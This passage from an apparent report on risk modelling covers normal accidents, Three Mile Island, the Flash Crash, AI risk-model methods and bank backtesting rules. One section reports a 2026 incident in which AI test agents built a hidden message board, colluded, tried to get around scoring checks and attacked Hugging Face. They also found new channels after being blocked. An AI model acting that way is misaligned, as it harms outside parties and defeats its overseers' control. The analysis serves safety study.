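The decisions matter more than the divergence index, because the index measures how fast a gap grows, not how large it is. If two committees start 0.01 apart and the gap grows exponentially at a rate of 0.095 per round, they are only 0.05 apart after 17 rounds. A gap that small won't change the decision if both committees strongly prefer the same option. A gap that starts at 0.2 could change a close decision without growing. The index is more useful for judging whether a longer discussion would make the decisions less stable.

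Cost keeps most such experiments small and short. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once each with teams of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens. The committees had five members, and the programming teams had nine. Anthropic ran groups of up to 80 agents, but only for 12 hours. Baumann and Starnini could use 1,000 agents because each one only had to answer yes or no.

The theory of learning in games does not settle whether a larger group of agents will be less stable, so a company planning to run 1,000 agents could first test groups of 10, 30 and 100. If the agents' decisions became less stable at each step, the company would have no basis for assuming that 1,000 agents would behave like 100.

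## Accident reports: what interaction does outside the laboratory

Researchers keep their groups of agents small and choose what the agents can reach. Accident investigators study systems at full size, including links nobody meant to create. They can't rerun an accident with one thing changed, so their reports are weaker evidence about causes than experiments are. But the reports can reveal failures a risk model left out.

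### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published his theory of accidents in 1984 and later summarized it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators, so designers add alarms and backups. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that designers didn't expect and training didn't cover, and they defeat these safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident and considers it "normal", though it may be very rare, because the possibility is built into the system.

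Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways operators can't readily foresee or observe. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one step to warm an earlier one is complex in this sense. An assembly line is linear, because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The second is tight coupling, meaning that the system has little slack. Steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and operators have few substitutes for a part that fails.

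| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines | Universities |

When a dam fails, nobody can stop the water, but engineers can understand what is happening. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. In a nuclear plant, a failure can spread before the operators understand it.

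Such accidents can be almost certain as a group even if each is too unlikely to list. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts and an accident requires four particular parts to fail together. There are about 41 billion sets of four. If one set in a million is dangerous, the plant has about 41,000 dangerous sets. If each has a one in 10 million chance of failing in a given year, the plant has a 0.4% chance of an accident that year. A hundred such plants would average one accident every 2.4 years, even though an analyst could reasonably have dismissed every dangerous set.

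Perrow doubts that better management can solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organization. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from people who can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions from the operators closest to the equipment, because only they can make sense of an unexpected interaction. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

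### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel still needed cooling. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Rising pressure then opened a relief valve, which stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led operators to believe the relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

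As the pressure fell, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the tank where operators measured the water level. The gauge correctly showed that this tank was nearly full, although the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill, so they cut back the emergency water supply. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

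He counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could make the readings misleading.

Other people had foreseen part of this. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. In September 1977, as later at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency water. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the fuel was unharmed. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote warnings about the event, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, whose training did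 not cover the interaction even though it was predictable.

### Objections to the theory

Perrow placed systems on his grid by judgement, and critics object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. If analysts judge a system complex only after it has had a baffling accident, the theory can't be proved wrong. In reply, Perrow cites Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker's study of the petroleum industry, which measured both properties and supported the theory. But he also uses the year 2000 to show how easily people misjudge coupling. Many feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a chain of failures. Many small systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

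The theory also covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

Another objection comes from research on high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous technology for decades with few serious accidents. Researchers including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte attribute these records to constant training, learning from experience, and safety goals at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this account and normal accident theory on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found that the high-reliability account fit poorly. Training was often ineffective, and groups protecting their own interests kept the organizations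 from learning. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices can do more harm than good.

A good safety record can't settle the dispute. Thirty years without a catastrophe shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average rate is below about one every ten years. Perrow expects system accidents to be much rarer than that, which also makes his theory hard to refute. Air traffic control may owe part of its record to looser coupling, since Perrow notes that spacing rules and narrower routes gave controllers more slack. Training and redesign can both reduce risk, but neither side has shown that an organization can train its staff for an interaction nobody has imagined.

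### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m., a large fund's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

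The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their reconstruction that September. High-frequency traders, whose software may hold a contract for only seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Under a 9% rule, an increase in volume from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute raises sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, even if no new buyers arrive.

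The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. But many individual shares were still falling because the firms that usually traded them had withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some for a cent or less. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

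Readers of the same official report disagreed about what caused the flash crash. According to the WatersTechnology column *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, the report traced the crash to a single trade. But CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Slow data may have added to the confusion. ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) notes that New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities were at least 5 to 20 seconds late for more than five minutes.

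Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later studied records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In their view, these traders did not trigger the crash, but their usual behaviour made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

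The best clue to the fund's role is that it had made a sale at least as large within the previous year without causing a crash. In that earlier sale, the fund took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, taking account of price and time. On 6 May it took about 20 minutes. The order's size alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash, and its speed probably mattered, though the market was also unusually nervous that day. The five-second pause is also a single case. It gave buyers time to return, and prices then recovered, but nobody knows what would have happened without it.

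### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of how the agents in the July 2026 incident behaved as a group. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help there, which started a message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

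The agents soon organized themselves. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents invented personal mailboxes, calls to hold or veto an action, and eventually signatures to prevent impersonation. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and recruiters pressured agents with little computing budget left.

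About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. They recognized that it was unethical and outside their tasks, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the board's research would be useful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes one agent that justified continuing with the words "peers doing it".

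According to METR, the agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. In its technical report, OpenAI instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR's account has more support because its investigators traced the agents' messages and reasoning in detail.

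### Whether anyone could have listed this path

A risk assessment of single agents could have found some of the contributing factors. OpenAI found afterwards that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Someone testing one agent on an impossible task could have seen it start to explore its surroundings.

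Such a test would probably have missed the message board, because only a few agents needed to invent it. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board, a test of 1,000 agents, one at a time, would have a 90% chance of finding none that did. But if 30,000 agents ran together, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would start a board, and the other agents would only have to find it.

The assessors could not have learned what a group could do by giving a single agent a simulated message board and recording whether it joined in, much as Baumann and Starnini questioned one agent about its contacts. An agent in this test stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never learn how it was scored, but it could arrange for the agents still running to find out. METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have matched some of the group's results.

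Several people had predicted the incident in outline. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues had listed collusion among the main risks, and *Safety's Second Way* points out that researchers had already proposed monitoring groups of agents for collusion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the agents' behaviour to an existing list of signs of losing control over AI.

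The details still surprised specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five mistaken expectations in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had assumed, for example, that a few agents had broken out separately and that they wanted the answers, and she had not expected agents to sacrifice their own results for the group. A broad prediction such as "agents may collude" was too vague for an event tree, but it was specific enough to justify monitoring shared services and preparing to stop a test quickly, neither of which requires estimating a probability.

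OpenAI also had its own warnings. Agents had left notes for one another during training in May, and an internal team noticed a message board late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another board, and they decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI wiped the service and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day the agents found a new way to communicate. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered.

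OpenAI is too generous in attributing the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The first two were standing features of the test, and agents had been building message boards for two months. The scale of the agents' cooperation was new, but OpenAI had already seen what led to it. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the way OpenAI managed the risk.

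### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Warnings look clearer once people know that an accident followed. In an example from Perrow, safety inspectors declared a chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas in 1985. Afterwards, they called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined its owner. Similarly, the alert of 27 June now looks like an obvious reason to stop the test, but OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

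Accident reports also share the bias of studies that look only at collapsed ecosystems. Perrow complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame those conditions without checking whether other plants had both without an accident.

METR had this problem too, because its records cover only agents that used the message board and so can't show why most of the agents never did. The investigators could not run the main model again, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, mostly running on a model that had taken part in the attack. The case shows that such attacks can happen, but no one can use it to calculate how often they will happen.

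### Surprises and near misses

A single accident that follows an unlisted path proves that a risk model's list of hazards is incomplete, but it does not show how much is missing. Near misses help estimate that because they are more common than accidents.

After gas from a chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Perrow explains that the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing, such as the wrong wind direction or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. If analysts knew only that 20 years had passed without a catastrophe, they could rule out only rates above about 0.15 a year. But they also know that releases occurred at a rate of 0.85 a year. If one such release in 50 met all the other conditions, the expected rate of catastrophes would be 0.017 a year,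 or one in 59 years. The one in 50 is a guess, but analysts can study it using weather and population records.

Near misses can also expose gaps in emergency plans. During floods in England in 2007, the water stopped two centimetres short of a critical electricity substation. Lodge, in *The Public Management of Risk*, reports that losing the substation would have forced up to 1.5 million people to evacuate, and nobody knew whether repairs would take days or months. Crews had plenty of flood barriers, but some never arrived because the access roads were under water. A plan that treated flooding and barrier delivery as independent would have missed this problem.

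An operator can estimate how incomplete its list of accident paths is by checking each incident and near miss against the list as it stood beforehand. If 6 of 30 incidents followed paths that were not on the list, about 20% of future incidents will probably do the same, with a 95% confidence range of 8% to 39%. Once the operator adds those six paths to the list, it needs another way to estimate what is still missing. I. J. Good published one in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next incident will follow a path not yet seen is roughly the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If five paths appear once among the 30 incidents, that chance is about 17%. Some unseen paths may already be on the list, so the chance that the next incident will follow an unlisted path could be lower.

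These estimates depend on how finely the operator divides the paths. "Agents communicated" would be one path under a broad scheme and several under a narrow one, so the operator should fix the scheme in advance. The estimates measure how often surprises happen but not how severe they are. A software update can also make the old count irrelevant. Staff need a way to report events that fit no category, because a form that lists only known hazards will always produce a surprise count of zero.

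## Current AI risk models and what their authors say they cannot do

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can't estimate how likely one is by counting past cases. They have to build the figure from smaller estimates, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did for nuclear accidents. Much of this work starts with people misusing AI for cyberattacks, where at least some data exist.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares two leading methods, scenario models and Bayesian networks, and reports the views of 22 experts on the field from a workshop. Malcolm Murray and Krystal Jackson co-wrote it and were also lead authors on the papers that proposed the two methods, so much of the criticism is of their own work.

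### Attempts, steps and damage

In the scenario method of Murray and colleagues (2025), analysts pick representative scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, target and attack. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first make these estimates for attackers without AI, using historical data, and then estimate how much AI changes each quantity.

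As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransom attacks a year. They get into a company's network half of the time, then spread through it 20% of the time, then collect a ransom 30% of the time. Each successful attack does $2 million of damage, so the expected total is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × $2 million = $60 million a year.

If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the three chances to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the total becomes

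1,500 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × $2 million = $288 million a year.

In the model, a safeguard would help most at the second step. Returning that step to its old value would cut the damage to $144 million, compared with $216 million for the third step and $240 million for the first.

Experts are rarely sure of these probabilities, so for each step the analysts use the experts' estimates to fit a curve showing how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. A computer picks a random value from each curve, multiplies these values together, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives a range for the yearly damage.

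The experts assess a particular AI model by estimating what its scores on tests of hacking skill imply for each step. These estimates are weakly supported, because a test can show that an ability exists but not how often criminals would use it successfully. Few people understand both the attacks and AI well enough to make the estimates, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the estimates would come from the same kind of system that the analysts are assessing.

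Most current models also treat their inputs as independent. That is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, depending on how capable the AI is. If a simulation draws the four values separately, the average chance of a complete attack is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If the values are either all low or all high, the average is (0.1⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2, or 3.1%, nearly four times as high.

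Accounting for links between a model's inputs takes many more estimates. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs form 45. The strength of each link may be so uncertain that including it does not improve the model's estimate.

### Networks for judging thresholds

A Bayesian network can represent some of these links. It combines a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and a table of the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and others, uses one to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a threshold set by a regulator. A high enough probability could trigger a response such as a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment.

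A very small network might have two causes. The percentages below are invented, and show the probability of crossing the threshold.

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is good at hacking** | 40% | 10% |
| **AI is poor at hacking** | 5% | 1% |

If analysts think the AI has an even chance of being good at hacking, and put the chance of weak defences at 40%, the overall probability is about 12%. Suppose the rule is to pause deployment above 15%. If a test shows that the AI is good at hacking, the probability rises to

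0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%,

and the company has to pause. If it could then show that the chance of weak defences was only 10%, the probability would fall to 13% and deployment could go ahead.

The network is therefore useful for decisions if its entries are roughly right. In practice, experts estimate those entries with little data, and each yes-or-no cause added to an effect doubles the number of entries in that effect's table.

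A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop. If it shows attacks leading companies to improve their defences, it can't also show those defences changing the attackers' choice of method. Analysts can get around this by giving each month its own copy of the network, so that this month's defences affect next month's attacks, but then they have to estimate many more links.

Scenario models also handle change poorly. Most describe one likely attack against an assumed defence at a single point in time. In the ransom example, attackers might find a way around a safeguard on the second step. If the new route succeeded 8% of the time overall, the damage would be $240 million instead of the predicted $144 million. The regulator would then have done better to protect the third step, which every attacker who wants a ransom must complete.

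Frequent updates would help. The workshop's participants generally wanted events such as the release of a much more capable AI model to trigger updates, but they doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to cover a wider range of harms. Nuclear engineers can build an event tree from parts with known failure rates, but a modern AI model doesn't divide into such parts and may fail in ways that no one has included in the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

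The assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, what it has the means to do, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace possible paths from these features to harms, and work backwards from each harm to the features that could enable it. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a software tool combines the estimates into a report card.

The estimates are in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because there is too little data for precise figures. Multiplying two bands produces a wider one. If assessors put the likelihood of a harm at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year and its toll at between 100 and 1,000 deaths, the expected toll is between 0.01 and 1 death a year. The regulator can tell whether the risk exceeds its limit only if the limit lies outside that range.

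### Missing scenarios and missing outcomes

A systematic search makes it harder to overlook a harm, but nobody has an objective test of whether a list of scenarios is long enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed catalogues of attacks, coverage is partial. The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on the risk.

A lower bound on risk can justify refusing permission but not granting it. Suppose the limit is 1% a year. If the listed scenarios add up to 2%, the risk is too high whatever the model omits, unless the experts have overestimated them. If the scenarios add up to 0.2%, the regulator still needs to know whether the omitted risks add less than 0.8%.

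Analysts also can't backtest these models against catastrophes that haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, analysts will find it harder to learn how successful attacks would be without it.

Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. They can have novice hackers attempt one step of an attack, some with an AI model and some without, and compare the difference in results with the risk model's estimate for that step. In the ransom example, such a trial could check whether AI doubles the chance of spreading through a network. It couldn't show how many criminals will try, or whether the list of scenarios is complete.

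### The case for modelling anyway

Jackson and colleagues argue that models can be useful even if their estimates of a risk differ widely, because they may still rank safeguards in the same order. Suppose a second team expects ten times as many ransom attacks. It would estimate the damage at $2.88 billion instead of $288 million, but protecting the second step would still halve it. An error in the number of attempts or the damage per attack changes the estimates for all three options by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Errors in the chances of success can change the order, and so can attackers who find a way around a safeguard.

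A ranking is enough if the regulator has already decided to pay for one safeguard and only needs to choose which. But whether to pay at all depends on the size of the risk. Protecting the second step for $50 million a year is worthwhile if the damage is $288 million, but not if it is $28.8 million.

### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Researchers can test the reliability of such rankings in a model of many agents. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage clients' savings. Each agent forms views on 20 large US companies, adjusts the client's holdings, runs an automatic risk check every day, and trades. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target. Thirty per cent halve their holdings once the client's losses exceed 15%. Their selling can set off more selling, as in the loop Danielsson and Shin described.

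Kohli took the underlying price changes from real records for 1990 to 2022, and based the market shares of AI providers and the similarity of their models' outputs on published measurements. In the main result, the agents alone had a 1% chance of causing a five-day market fall of more than 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

Ordinary volatility barely rose, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the danger. For the same reason, ordinary market data would be a poor check on the simulation.

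Kohli then compared safeguards, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Safeguard | Change in the five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | About 0% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' trades on heavy selling days | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Having more providers made no difference because agents with different views mostly move money from one share to another, whereas the whole market falls when the agents' risk rules make them all sell at once. But more providers did limit the harm when one failed. A burst of false pessimism from the dominant provider lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it came from one of ten equal providers.

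The estimated harm varied greatly between crises. When Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they made the lowest point 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began buying back before the market reached bottom. The benefit of the combined safeguards was more consistent, reducing the largest fall caused by the agents by an average of 62% across seven crises. In 14 further tests that varied assumptions such as trading volume and the effect of sales on prices, the safeguards reduced the five-day fall by 59% to 70%.

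However, the best individual safeguard changed with the structure of the model. In the full simulation, when rules were triggered by volatility, varying the settings reduced the fall by 65% and slower trading by only 19%. When rules were triggered by losses, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Simplified mathematics had suggested nearly the opposite, that slower trading would help with volatility rules but not with loss rules.

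Kohli acknowledges that there is not yet a large body of data on trades by real AI wealth managers. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulated market also has no traders who try to profit by anticipating these agents.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models would follow one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment first run with financial professionals. The language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But models explicitly guided to maximize profit began to copy others when doing so was profitable. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), researchers have yet to test which behaviour dominates in live markets, and no study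 it found had recorded coordination between different firms' agents there. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which uses language models in simulated financial settings, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

### Agents that belong to different organizations

Kohli's safeguards would work only if someone could impose them on many firms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, examines who could do that. It sorts systems of agents into three tiers.

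In the first tier, one organization controls every agent and can change or stop any of them, as when a company's purchasing agents deal only with one another. In the second, several organizations' agents share a market with agreed rules, so the operator of the imaginary purchasing market could impose spending caps, but no single company could. In the third, agents meet on the open internet and no central authority governs them, so there might be nobody to enforce a spending cap even if it were the best safeguard in a simulation.

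The framework identifies who can act on each risk and which risks no one can act on. That can expose a weak point without an estimate of its probability. The framework is deliberately selective, so it can still miss scenarios. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight methods rely on features of current AI models that may not last.

### METR's review of a low-risk finding

AI companies have to judge whether the models they already use are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk from misalignment, which means an AI model acting on aims that its developers didn't intend. Its argument consists of claims whose likelihoods are expressed in words. One claim is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to run through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing, and another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

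Modest differences in such judgements can change the estimated risk tenfold. An assessor who puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 1% and the chance of stopping the harm at 80% gets a risk of 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Another who puts them at 5% and 60% gets 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

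The reviewers were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would often produce it when the risk is high. For example, if a company's methods would lead it to report a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, the finding multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

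The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

If the risk is low because models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it may not stay low as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly become far more capable. Cotra also considers companies' safety claims too imprecise for outsiders to verify, and wants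 much more of the underlying evidence made public.

### Ranking safeguards and certifying safety

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the same model may be good enough for one use and inadequate for another. Enforcing a risk limit may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, while a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough for choosing between safeguards. The uses differ in what the model has to get right and in how far anyone can check it:

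| Use | What the model must get right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weak point | That a step or a shared dependency exists | Inspect or test that part |
| Ranking safeguards | Their relative effects, including how people respond | Run trials of single steps and compare models with different structures |
| Showing that a risk is too high | The probability of enough paths to exceed the limit | Check the evidence for those paths |
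| Certifying that a catastrophe is unlikely enough | The combined probability of all paths, including unlisted ones | No direct check without a long record |

The doubt that Ord and colleagues describe also matters most in certification. If a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's assessment is badly flawed, and that the yearly risk would be 1% in that case, the reviewer's estimate of the total yearly risk must be at least one in 1,000, however low the company's own figure is. To meet a limit of one in 10,000, the company would need stronger evidence that the assessment is sound, or safeguards that would limit the damage if it is wrong.

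## Rules that already say when to stop using a model

A company that has spent years building a risk model has an incentive to keep trusting it, and so does a regulator that has issued permits based on it. A switching rule specifies in advance which observation will end the model's use and which fallback will replace it. Bank supervisors, fisheries commissions and flood planners already use such rules, or parts of them.

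### Counting a bank's bad days

The oldest rule of this kind in banking dates from January 1996, when the Basel Committee published its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. Each day, a bank compares its trading result with its one-day 99% value at risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss counts as an exception. The supervisor counts the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year.

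A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions in that time. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

(250 choose k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding up the results for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more 10.8% of the time. A model whose losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, has four or fewer 43.9% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets out these probabilities for several degrees of error. They give the following chances of landing in each of the three zones that supervisors use (the current text calls the yellow zone amber):

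| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the boundary only exchanges one error for the other. If supervisors waited for seven exceptions, they would wrongly suspect a correct model just 1.4% of the time, but they would miss the model with twice the proper rate of exceptions 76.4% of the time. The Committee found no single threshold that kept both errors low, so it set three zones. With 1,000 days of data, a threshold of 15 exceptions would give a false alarm only about 8% of the time and miss the same faulty model only about 10% of the time. But collecting that data would take four years, and the bank would probably have changed its portfolio several times by then.

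In the green zone, the bank multiplies the capital figure from its model by 1.5. Five exceptions put the bank in the yellow zone and raise the multiplier to 1.70. Ten put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 or the supervisor may instead forbid the model. Supervisors need to use judgement in the yellow zone because many of the models there are sound. Suppose one bank in ten has a model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate, and the rest have correct models. Only about 37% of the banks with five or more exceptions would then have a faulty model.

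Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the reported 99% VaR is really a 98% VaR. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss. The first increase, from 1.50 to 1.70, is based on this ratio. The Committee acknowledges that fat tails may require a larger increase. For the fat-tailed distribution used earlier to explain Goldman Sachs's losses, the ratio is 1.30, so the penalty could leave a bank short of capital even after the test had correctly found the fault.

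Exceptions also tend to cluster. Buttle (2026) reports in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* that they more than doubled at US banks in the volatile third quarter of 2026. When several banks' models fail in the same quarter, the cause is more likely to be a change in the market than separate bad luck at each bank. Raising every bank's capital requirement then can trigger the forced selling that Danielsson and Shin describe.

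### Testing the model without waiting for losses

The rules the Committee drew up after the 2008 crisis also test each trading desk separately. In the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk loses the use of its model after more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. The first limit is lenient, because a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days has only a 48% chance of breaching the limit within the year. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate that day's result or its VaR.

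Two further tests don't depend on bad days at all. One asks whether there are enough data to model a risk factor, meaning a price or rate that affects the value of the desk's holdings. A bank's own valuation doesn't count as a real price, but its own transactions, verified transactions between other independent parties, and quotes at which someone is committed to trade all do. Under the Committee's model requirements, the bank needs at least 24 real prices a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. Alternatively, it can show 100 in the past year. It may count only one price a day. The purpose, according to the EBA's *Final RTS on criteria for assessing risk factor modellability* (2020), is to make sure that the factors in the model are liquid and observable enough. (The EBA is the European Union's banking authority.)

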